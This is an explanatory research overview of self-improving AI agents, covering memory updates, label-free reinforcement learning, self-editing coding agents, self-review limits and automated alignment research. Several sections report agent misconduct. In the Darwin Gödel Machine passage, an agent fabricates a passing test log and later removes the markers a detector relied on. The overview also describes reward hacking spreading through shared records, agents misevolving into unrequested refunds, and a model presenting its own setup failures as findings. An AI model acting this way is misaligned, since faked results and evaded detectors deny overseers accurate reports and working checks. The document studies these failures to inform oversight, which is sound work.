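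A model can also delete too much when it looks for outdated facts. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method called ERASE, in which a model reviews the stored facts most similar to each new one and keeps, rewrites or deletes them. Only about 1 per cent of the final answers were out of date. But afterwards, no version of 13 per cent of the facts could be found, because the model had deleted facts about people or things that the new information did not affect.

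Broad rules for deleting memories cause the same kind of loss. Canedo (2026), in *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory*, studied agents that remember how to fix rejected requests to a server. When some of the server's data changed, one rule deleted every fix for the same table, including those that still worked. For five of seven models, the share of affected requests that succeeded on the first try dropped to zero. Canedo proposes that the server include information about when each suggested fix stops being valid. That would be external feedback, and it requires the server's owner to cooperate.

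Alternatively, a memory system can replace an old fact without deleting it. *Ground Truth First* (2026) tested a memory in which the new record includes a sentence mentioning the previous value, and the old record is kept but marked as replaced. With this memory, the system correctly answered 120 of 123 questions about changed facts and 79 of 81 questions about past values. Keeping each version as a separate linked entry got 72 of those 81 right, because the linked entries brought old values back into the model's context. But the method still depends on recognising which facts replace which. In one case, the system replaced a permanent allergy with a passing cold because it had filed the allergy under the person's current state of health.

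## Changing the model's weights or the agent's code

An agent that changes its own weights or code can use what it has learned without first retrieving the right note from memory. But a bad change can affect every later task, so the signal used to decide which changes to keep matters even more than it does for memory.

### Rewards a model can give itself

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model writes several answers to a problem, each answer earns a number called a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers with high rewards more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

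Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers to a problem get the same reward, the model learns nothing from it. In ordinary training on maths problems, an answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. Label-free methods replace the known solution with something the model can work out for itself.

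One substitute for external feedback is a vote among the model's own answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, rewards answers that agree with the most common one.

Another is confidence. Intuitor, also from 2025, uses a measure called self-certainty, which He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, write as

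r = average over the answer's tokens of KL(U‖π)

Here π is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, U gives every token the same probability, and KL measures how far apart the two are. With only two possible tokens, an even split would score 0, a split of 90 to 10 about 0.51, and a split of 99 to 1 about 1.61. The score does not depend on whether the answer is right.

A model can also grade its own work. In self-rewarding language models, a 2024 method, the model judges its own replies and trains on those judgements over several rounds. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the model's evaluation of each answer directly as the reward in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*. This raised accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 31.2 to 37.1 per cent. The models were small, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters.

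Pang and colleagues argue that the method works because judging a text is easier than writing one. In their test, a model with 780 million parameters wrote a sentence that correctly used a set of given words 27 per cent of the time, and correctly judged such sentences 42 per cent of the time. But each judgement was a yes or no, so random guessing would have been right half the time, and always answering "no" would have been right 73 per cent of the time. So the comparison doesn't show that this model could tell its good sentences from its bad ones.

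In a second, more informative experiment, the model replaced answers it judged wrong with new ones. Accuracy rose from 50.7 to 57.2 per cent on logic puzzles with three objects, but fell from 13.7 to 10.6 per cent on puzzles about tracking five shuffled objects.

### TTRL on a small batch

TTRL trains on the questions of the test itself, without their answers.

1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
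2. The harness takes the most common final answer as the label.
3. Each answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The algorithm updates the weights using 32 of the 64 answers.
5. The updated model answers again, which produces a new vote.

The table shows an invented batch of two problems with eight answers each.

| True answer | Sampled answers | Label from the vote | Advantage of matching answers | Advantage of the others |
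|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9 | 12 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 5 | 7, 7, 3, 5, 18, 22, 31, 40 | 7 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

On the first problem, the update is the same as it would be with the true answer. On the second, the label is wrong, but five of the eight rewards are still right because the wrong answers 3, 18, 22, 31 and 40 earn zero. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why TTRL works on hard problems. When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 competition, only 37 per cent of the labels were right, but 92 per cent of the rewards were. The model's mistakes were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6 per cent of all answers.

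Counting correct rewards makes the signal look better than it is. On the second problem, only the two wrong 7s become more likely, and the right answer becomes less likely. GRPO also gives each 7 a larger push than each correct 12, because fewer answers agreed with the label.

### What label-free training gained

Even so, the gains were large. The researchers ran TTRL separately on each test, and the table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly before and after.

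| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

After Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on AMC, its single answers were over 20 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among 16 answers from the original model, so it did more than learn to repeat its original majority answers. Zuo and colleagues credit the repeated voting, since a better model produces better labels for the next round. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on tests other than the one it had trained on. On MATH-500 it did almost as well as a version trained on the same questions with the true answers.

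Some of the improvement probably came from answering in a more usable form. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26 per cent of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 36 per cent of those of medium difficulty. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, out of a maximum of 3,072. After training, it solved 71 per cent of them in an average of 624 tokens. Since the untrained model did worse on the easiest problems than on medium ones, and wrote more about them, its failures there seem to have come from rambling rather than a lack of mathematical knowledge. On the hardest problems, where knowledge matters more, accuracy rose from 22 to 39 per cent.

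### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran the same kind of training for longer and on larger sets of problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. At its best, the model was right about twice as often as before training. For two of the training sets, it essentially matched the best result of training with true answers.

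On the third, a set of about 17,000 difficult problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with true answers continued to improve accuracy. As accuracy fell, the reward for answers that agreed with each other rose sharply. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum reward because the model's answers to any given problem all match.

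The collapse also occurs with rewards that don't use voting. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO with five rewards based on voting or confidence, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. Accuracy took longest to fall with voting and self-certainty. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, since each extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards based on low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the next token, led to repetitive text. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

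He and colleagues explain this as sharpening towards the majority answer. If p is the probability of that answer, and the update could go all the way to its optimum, the new probability would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β)/(p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly the algorithm resists changes to the model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40 per cent would go to 64, 83 and then 93 per cent. Real updates cover only part of that distance each time, but they move in the same direction, whether the answer is right or wrong.

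The researchers also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its initial answer. In two, training replaced a wrong answer with a right one, and in one it did the reverse.

### When label-free rewards stop helping

Models are much less likely to collapse when they train on a small set of problems. In He and colleagues' experiments, the model never collapsed when it trained on 32 problems and always did with 512. This fits TTRL, whose tests contain 30 to 500 questions. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the model's answers to each question soon all agree. The answers then earn the same reward, so the model stops changing. With thousands of problems, the model keeps meeting questions on which its answers disagree, and the easiest way to remove the disagreement is to give the same answer to every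 question.

Training can even help when nearly all the labels are wrong. In one experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always incorrect. Training on those answers made the model more certain of its mistakes, but its scores on two other tests rose. The model could hardly have learned any mathematics from these labels, so the gain must come from a general change in how it answers.

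Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent collapse on DAPO. They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of labelled problems, which worked but required external feedback. They also took all the labels from votes by the original model, so the model in training could not change its own targets. This kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. Finally, they trained on the easiest third of the problems, which the model could select without labels by choosing those with the clearest majorities. The model kept improving through three passes over the data. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reduced collapse by separating the reward from the model in training.

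None of these methods can identify a confident mistake. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of wrong labels. A small sample may by chance miss the model's most likely answer, or that answer may be wrong. Drawing more samples fixes only the first problem. When the most likely answer is wrong, more samples make it more likely to win, as in ordinary voting. The paper's method makes more cautious updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it cannot distinguish a wrong answer with a clear majority from a right one.

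An experimenter can also reward variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove that a term that treats all answers alike never changes their order of popularity, so it can keep the right answer among the samples but cannot make it the most popular. When they added a bonus for rare answers to TTRL on MATH-500, the model no longer collapsed. Compared with plain TTRL, at least one of 32 sampled answers was right more often, but a single sampled answer was right less often. The bonus is therefore useful mainly if something else can pick out the right answer later. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a tool-based check to the vote, which can overturn a popular wrong answer.

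Studies disagree about which models benefit. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that rewards based on a model's internal signals helped base models early in training but did little for models already trained to follow instructions. TTRL substantially raised the scores of several models that already had such training, including a reasoning model that went from 51.7 to 69.2 per cent on AIME 2024. However, it trained the models on the test questions, where becoming more consistent directly raises the score.

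He and colleagues propose using the time a model takes to collapse under label-free training to forecast how much it would gain from training with true answers. Among seven models, those that lasted longer gained more, and the forecast used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training. They define collapse as the point at which fewer than 1 per cent of rewards are accurate, so finding it requires the true answers, although they say the forecast needs no labels.

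### Why random rewards can raise scores

A gain from label-free training doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that contained less and less information about correctness.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The true answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
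| An answer matching a wrong label | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Majority voting beat a coin toss by less than 6 points. Shafayat and colleagues used this model for all their experiments, and it also had some of the largest gains from TTRL. Much of the early improvement in those studies could therefore have occurred with a reward that contained no information about the problems.

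The useless rewards rarely helped models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, which mostly stayed level or got worse. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models and found that it consistently improved Qwen models but often didn't improve others. This conflicts with Zuo and colleagues' finding that TTRL improved Llama 3.1 8B on all four tests. The two groups used different training settings, and Zuo and colleagues report that poor settings can make TTRL fail.

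Shao and colleagues trace part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math's habit, learned in its original training, of often reasoning by writing Python code, even though it can't run the code. On MATH-500, 65 per cent of its answers contained code, and 60.9 per cent of those were right, compared with 28.0 per cent of the rest. After training with any of the useless rewards, about 90 per cent or more of its answers contained code.

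That habit can explain only part of the gain. The figures imply a starting score of about 49 per cent. If every answer had contained code and code had stayed as reliable as before, the score would have risen to 61 per cent, a gain of less than 12 points. The coin toss produced a gain of 21.4 points, so something else must have improved, perhaps how reliably the model finished its answers and put them in the required box.

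In a 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping to explain how rewards set by coin toss could favour some habits. Clipping is a limit in GRPO on how far one update can change a token's probability. Without it, random increases and decreases should cancel out. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent in either direction. A token with a probability of 90 per cent can never reach the upper limit of 108 per cent, but the lower limit can stop it at 72 per cent. The increases and decreases then no longer cancel out, and habits that are already common become more so.

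This explanation is disputed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares it with two others. The first is that the model had already seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems from memory when given the first 60 per cent of each, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Similarly, on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, true labels had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The second explanation is that strong models in general can benefit from random rewards. The argument for this is that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's output is.

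The prompt may supply the missing information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The instruction can trigger useful behaviour, and some of the random updates then reinforce it. In all of these accounts, training brings out abilities that the model already had.

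### Problems the model writes itself

In self-play, a model also writes the problems. Usually one copy, the proposer, writes a problem and another, the solver, attempts it. The proposer has to aim for medium difficulty, because the solver learns nothing if all its attempts earn the same reward. Systems differ mainly in how they decide whether the solver was right.

In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, a proposer writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. A solver must then predict the output, find an input that produces it, or work out the program from examples. If the program returns the second-largest distinct number in a list and the input is [5, 5, 3], the computer returns 3, even if every copy of the model predicts 5.

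R-Zero, from the same year, has the solver answer each question several times and takes the majority answer as correct. In the same example, if most attempts gave 5, R-Zero would train the solver to answer 5. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver's confidence in its answer is about 50 per cent. Because these rewards come from the model alone, He and colleagues class R-Zero with TTRL, whereas they class Absolute Zero as having an external reward.

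Both papers reported gains from training without human-written problems. Absolute Zero raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model by 10.2 points across programming and maths tests. R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 6.5 points on maths. The models and tests differ, so these numbers do not show which method is better.

The accuracy of R-Zero's labels fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third, as the proposer learned to write harder questions. This follows from the design, because the proposer is trained to write questions on which the solver's answers are split, and a vote among those answers is least reliable on such questions. A Python interpreter is no less accurate on harder problems, but it doesn't show whether a problem is worth learning from, and it works only for tasks that can be written as programs.

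He and colleagues tested a case in between, in which models combined given numbers to reach a target and then judged their own solutions when prompted. One model that could already follow instructions improved from just above 60 per cent to over 80, and self-checking worked much better than a confidence reward. After about 200 steps, a model briefly learned to get wrong solutions past its own checks, but the checks' accuracy then recovered. This kind of arithmetic is easy to verify, so the result may not extend to tasks where a model's judgement is weaker.

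### Moving experience from memory into weights

An agent that keeps notes can also train on them and then delete them. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats training and deletion as separate decisions, because training on a note does not guarantee that the model has learned from it.

ENGRAM sorts the agent's records by skill, such as choosing product options in a web shop. It trains the model on a skill if the agent has mastered it well enough and has enough records of it, or if a stronger teacher model has supplied enough successful demonstrations. The demonstrations matter for skills that the agent can't yet perform at all. Training adds a small set of weights, called an adapter, to the original model.

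The harness then tests the skill on steps from successful attempts that it kept out of training. Let W be the share that the updated model gets right without its records, and M the share that the original model gets right with them. The harness removes the records from memory only if

W − M ≥ δ and W > α

where δ is the smallest acceptable difference and α a minimum score. Suppose δ is −10 percentage points and α is 60 per cent. If W is 85 and M is 90, the records can go. If W is 55 and M is 60, the difference is the same, but the records stay because the model is not yet good enough. A skill that contributed no usable training examples also keeps its records.

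With Qwen3-8B, ENGRAM had the highest average score on four of six benchmarks and came within 1.6 percentage points of the top score on the other two. In a separate comparison, deleting records after this test performed almost as well as keeping them all. It performed better than deleting them right after training or deleting the same number at random.

The test covers only single steps, and an agent can get most steps right and still fail the task. It also compares the updated model with the original one, so deleting the records can pass the test even if the updated model would do better with them. The environment, not the agent, determines which attempts succeeded, and a stronger model supplies demonstrations, much as one did when Lenton and colleagues trained weights for Continual-ARC.

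### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in 2025, changes the agent's code and leaves the model's weights fixed. It starts with an archive containing one coding agent. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few offspring. The parent studies records of its failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

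The archive keeps weaker versions too, because a change that doesn't help at first may lead to a better agent several steps later. The system did worse when the researchers removed the archive, and also when the agent that made the edits could not improve.

The share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step in which the agent makes several attempts and compares them. Choosing the best of many versions by their benchmark scores exaggerates the gain somewhat. But the improved harness also helped with other models, so the improvements were not specific to one model.

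The selection signal is external throughout. People wrote the tests that determine whether a patch works, and the agent's opinion of its own edits does not affect its score. This is the same kind of loop an engineer follows when revising a harness in response to test results, except that a model proposes the revisions.

The researchers also reported that an agent fabricated a log showing that its tests had passed, when it had never run them. It later read the log and took it as proof that its code worked. The researchers then gave the system the goal of reducing such fabrications, which they detected using special markers in the logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions prohibited this. It continued to fabricate results, but the detector could no longer identify them. The researchers caught this because they had a record of every change and read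 the code.

An agent that edits its own harness might also get better at making further edits, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from September, concludes that systems can retain useful changes and that, in limited settings, some have improved how they produce later ones. It finds no study that establishes unrestricted self-improvement, or gains that reliably speed up. The main constraints it identifies include the quality of feedback, updates that interfere with one another, and the shortage of independent tests.

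## What this means for agents that oversee themselves

An agent that oversees itself must decide on its own whether its work is finished, correct and within its instructions. A coding agent makes all three decisions when it patches a login page, declares the bug fixed and publishes the change. If it overlooked the null case, the error may go unnoticed until an intruder finds it.

### Why repeated review has a floor

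Suppose 20 of every 100 outputs contain an error, and the agent's review cannot detect 40 per cent of those errors. Then 8 outputs stay wrong however often the agent looks. Let e be the share of outputs with an error, b the share of those errors that the reviewer cannot see, and c the chance that one review finds and fixes an error it can see. After n reviews, the share still wrong is

e[b + (1 − b)(1 − c)ⁿ]

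The part with the exponent shrinks towards zero and leaves a floor of eb, here 8 per cent.

The first review can make repeated review look more effective than it is. If c is 50 per cent, the first review fixes 6 of the 20 errors, or 30 per cent. An engineer who expected each later review to fix 30 per cent of the remaining errors would predict about 3 wrong outputs after five reviews, but more than 8 would remain.

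False alarms make this worse. Suppose that in each review the agent also flags one in 20 correct outputs as wrong, and a quarter of those false alarms lead it to introduce an error it cannot detect.

| Wrong outputs per 100 after | 1 review | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If each review removed 30% of errors | 14.0 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| With a blind spot | 14.0 | 11.0 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
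| With a blind spot and false alarms | 15.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 13.0 | 13.7 |

In the last row, the fourth review does more harm than good. The agent gets no sign of this, because the number of errors it can see keeps falling.

A second reviewer lowers the floor only if it catches some of the errors the first one misses. If it misses a share s of those errors, the new floor is ebs. An identical copy of the first reviewer has an s of 1 and leaves all 8 errors. A reviewer that misses 60 per cent of errors, regardless of what the first one missed, leaves 4.8. One that misses only 30 per cent of errors overall, but 70 per cent of those the first one missed, leaves 5.6. The weaker reviewer is the better choice here because the errors it misses overlap less with those the first one missed.

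The second reviewer also adds work, because someone has to decide which of its objections to accept. If the first reviewer has fixed every error it can detect and introduced none, 92 outputs are right and 8 are wrong. A second reviewer that finds 4.8 of the wrong ones and objects to 5 per cent of the right ones will raise about 9 objections, half of them false. The original agent is badly placed to judge them, since the valid objections all concern errors it could not detect.

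Agents can overcome some blind spots. A different prompt can expose errors that a model would otherwise leave uncorrected, as Tsui's experiments with the word "Wait" showed. Running a program can also reveal a hidden fault by causing a crash. The floor applies when an agent repeats the same review with the same information.

### Self-review in Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65 per cent of the criteria for human work. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

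An agent can have the relevant evidence and still misread it. While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Repeating a few of the failed runs with a larger budget would have exposed the mistake, but rereading the write-up probably would not have, because the conclusion followed from the data.

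The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. Fable 5.1 put too much information in a chart even after it was given many examples of Epoch AI's visual style. It became good enough at a simpler charting task to produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The staff, who could compare the charts with their own standard, made that decision.

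In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong reports on a second round, from November 2026. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how much checking a model's work needs.

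In the research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This is more serious than generous grading, because a model that added two points to every score would still rank the better piece first. An agent that ranks its own weaker draft above a colleague's will discard the better work when asked to choose.

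### Separating the builder from the evaluator

One remedy is to have one agent do the work and another judge it. *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), an article by an Anthropic engineer, describes this approach for web design and software. Claude tended to praise its own work confidently even when a person could see it was mediocre, especially in design, where no test gives a clear pass or fail.

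A separate evaluator was also lenient at first. It found real faults, then argued that they were minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed bugs that appeared only in unusual cases. The engineer read its logs for places where its judgement differed from a person's, then rewrote its instructions. After several rounds, the grading became reasonable. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

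For software, the harness had three agents: a planner, a builder and an evaluator. The planner expanded a short request into a specification. Before the builder started each part, it and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done. For one level editor, they listed 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running program as a user would and failed any part that scored below a threshold on any grading criterion.

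The engineer gave this harness and a single agent the same request, for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its game didn't respond to any input. The harness produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison used one run of each, and the planner, the written criteria and the extra computation could all have contributed to the better result, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the evaluator.

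The design experiments are another reason for caution. Both agents received the same four grading criteria, and even before the evaluator gave any feedback, the first designs were noticeably better than those produced with no prompting. Huang and colleagues similarly found that with Self-Refine, a clearer first prompt improved results more than the revisions did. Over 5 to 15 rounds, the evaluator's scores generally rose and then levelled off, but the engineer often preferred a design from the middle of a run to the last one.

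The evaluator's advantage came from using the program, which gave it observations the builder lacked, and from instructions that reflected the engineer's judgement. Those instructions were external feedback supplied in advance. Without either of these, the evaluator could not help much. When the agents built a program for composing music, the evaluator was of little use on musical taste because Claude cannot hear, a limitation both agents shared.

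A builder can also learn to satisfy the evaluator instead of the user. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, but training against AI graders would reward this behavior.

### Alignment research with and without a score

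Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as intended. Developers hope to delegate much of it to agents, which would then oversee the safety of other models and perhaps of their own successors. Two studies from August 2026 suggest that delegating this research works much better when an outside measure defines success.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the task of reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any result, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the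 score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline)/(optimum − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1 has closed half the gap to the maximum. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it left any benchmark unimproved.

For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise, so it mattered how broad the measure was, as well as whether the agents had one.

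The agents also beat methods proposed by 28 experienced researchers. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise their ideas, whereas the researchers submitted theirs once. The agents' figure is also somewhat inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

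External measures can also miss problems. The harness rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's general abilities, but scores for following instructions still fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The test had too few questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can rule out a collapse but cannot show that a model's abilities are unchanged.

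In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's score to 65 per cent on Petri, a behavioural audit in which language models invent scenarios and judge the replies. The released model scored 72 per cent. If the judge and the agent writing the data overlook the same kind of misconduct, the score can rise while the misconduct remains.

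*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for safety research, a decision for which no such score exists. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which the raters were confident and the ratings differed by at least two points. Other researchers would choose the higher-rated proposal an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60 per cent of the time, and nearly all the models were within two standard deviations of chance.

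With only 92 pairs, one standard deviation is about 5 percentage points, so even Fable 5's result is weak evidence of any skill. Fable 5 scored higher, 69 per cent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models' judgements depend too much on how closely each proposal answers it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

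The labels in *TASTE* are researchers' preferences, and researchers can be wrong about which project will succeed. Before discussion and filtering, their estimated agreement was only 53 per cent. A model that disagrees with them might occasionally be right, but nobody can yet tell when.

The two studies are compatible because the agents in the first one hardly needed to judge proposals. Testing a bad idea took half an hour on one processor, and it was clear from the score that the idea was bad. Starting from a researcher's idea instead of the agent's own made no difference to the final result. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods used the same basic technique. This kind of search is impossible when a trial takes months or when no one knows how to score the outcome. The agent must then pick good ideas before testing them, which is the skill that *TASTE* found lacking.

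*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research of this second kind could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so many agreeing results may provide much less evidence than they appear to. For example, ten reviewers that each have a 40 per cent chance of missing an error will all miss it about once in 10,000 cases if their misses are independent, but in 40 per cent of cases if they are copies with the same blind spot.

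### Learning bad conduct from experience

An agent that learns from what works may also learn to break rules, because breaking them sometimes works. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. If several agents share a record of their attempts, they can copy one another's successful cheats.

Xiong and colleagues found that agents tended to copy ordinary mistakes from stored attempts at similar tasks, so cheats might spread in the same way. If they do, a checker that marks a cheat as wrong but leaves it in the shared record may not stop other agents from copying it.

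An agent can become less safe through its own experience, without another agent's example to follow. *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a 2025 paper by Shao, Ren and colleagues, examined agents that change their own weights, memory, tools or workflow, and found that any of these changes could make them less safe. Some agents became less cautious as they accumulated memories, and some introduced security flaws when they built and reused tools. In one scenario, a customer service agent whose records link refunds to high ratings starts to offer refunds that nobody requested. The records may all be accurate, but the agent wrongly equates a good rating with good service.

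A rising success rate will not reveal this kind of decline. Experimenters can adapt Yu and colleagues' measure of forgetting to detect it if they count safe behaviour as one of the old skills. Suppose an agent's failure rate on customer requests falls from 30 to 20 per cent, while the share of improper refund requests that it approves rises from 2 to 10 per cent. The average of the two rates falls from 16 to 15 per cent, so a combined figure would hide the problem. Experimenters have to test safe behaviour separately after each update, with cases that the agent did not choose.

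Agents rarely cheated in the alignment experiments of Chen and colleagues. A monitor, followed by a full review, flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In 26 of these, the agent retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents copied the format of a benchmark or misdescribed their plans. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The agents were not strongly trying to avoid detection, so this low rate may not hold for models that pursue high scores more aggressively.

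An agent that reviews its own conduct has difficulty catching a bad lesson because it judges whether an action is allowed partly from its notes and from what others have done, and the lesson has changed both. The coding agent that fabricated a test log and later took it as proof had no accurate record left to check. Such a mistake, like Claude's false note about Mt. Moon, can persist until some process compares the notes with a record of what happened.

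### What self-review does well

Self-review is still useful because it catches errors before they reach a more expensive reviewer, and it may need only one or two extra model calls. The builder in Anthropic's harness checked its own work at the end of each stage before handing it over, so the evaluator didn't have to report faults the builder could find itself.

Self-review works best when the instructions contain a standard that the agent can apply mechanically. An agent can count the words in a summary, confirm that a file exists, or substitute a proposed solution into a formula, as in the SAT problems that Stav and colleagues tested. In these cases b and the false alarm rate are low, so repeated review is safe and useful.

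The floor also falls as models improve. A model that makes errors in 5 per cent of its outputs and fails to detect half of them has a floor of 2.5 per cent, well below the 8 per cent in the first example. The floor is lower even though the newer model misses a larger share of its errors, which may happen once the easy ones are gone.

Anthropic's engineer observed such a change between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.5, the evaluator caught significant faults throughout the build. With Opus 4.6, the builder handled many of the same tasks reliably by itself, so the evaluator was an unnecessary expense on those tasks. It still helped on harder work. In the music program, which took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

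Better models do not necessarily reduce the total need for outside review, because people give them harder tasks. The need shifts to tasks at the edge of the current model's abilities.

### Which decisions need an outside signal

An agent's review of its own work is quite useful when the task states the standard and the agent can test whether the work meets it, by computation or observation. Further review mostly repeats the agent's first opinion if only another person knows the standard, or if the agent would have to invent the expected result.

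| Decision | What the agent can check alone | What needs an outside signal |
|---|---|---|
| Is the work finished? | Whether each listed item exists and opens or runs | Whether the list covers what the user needs |
| Is it correct? | Calculations, stated constraints, crashes | Expected results that the task does not give |
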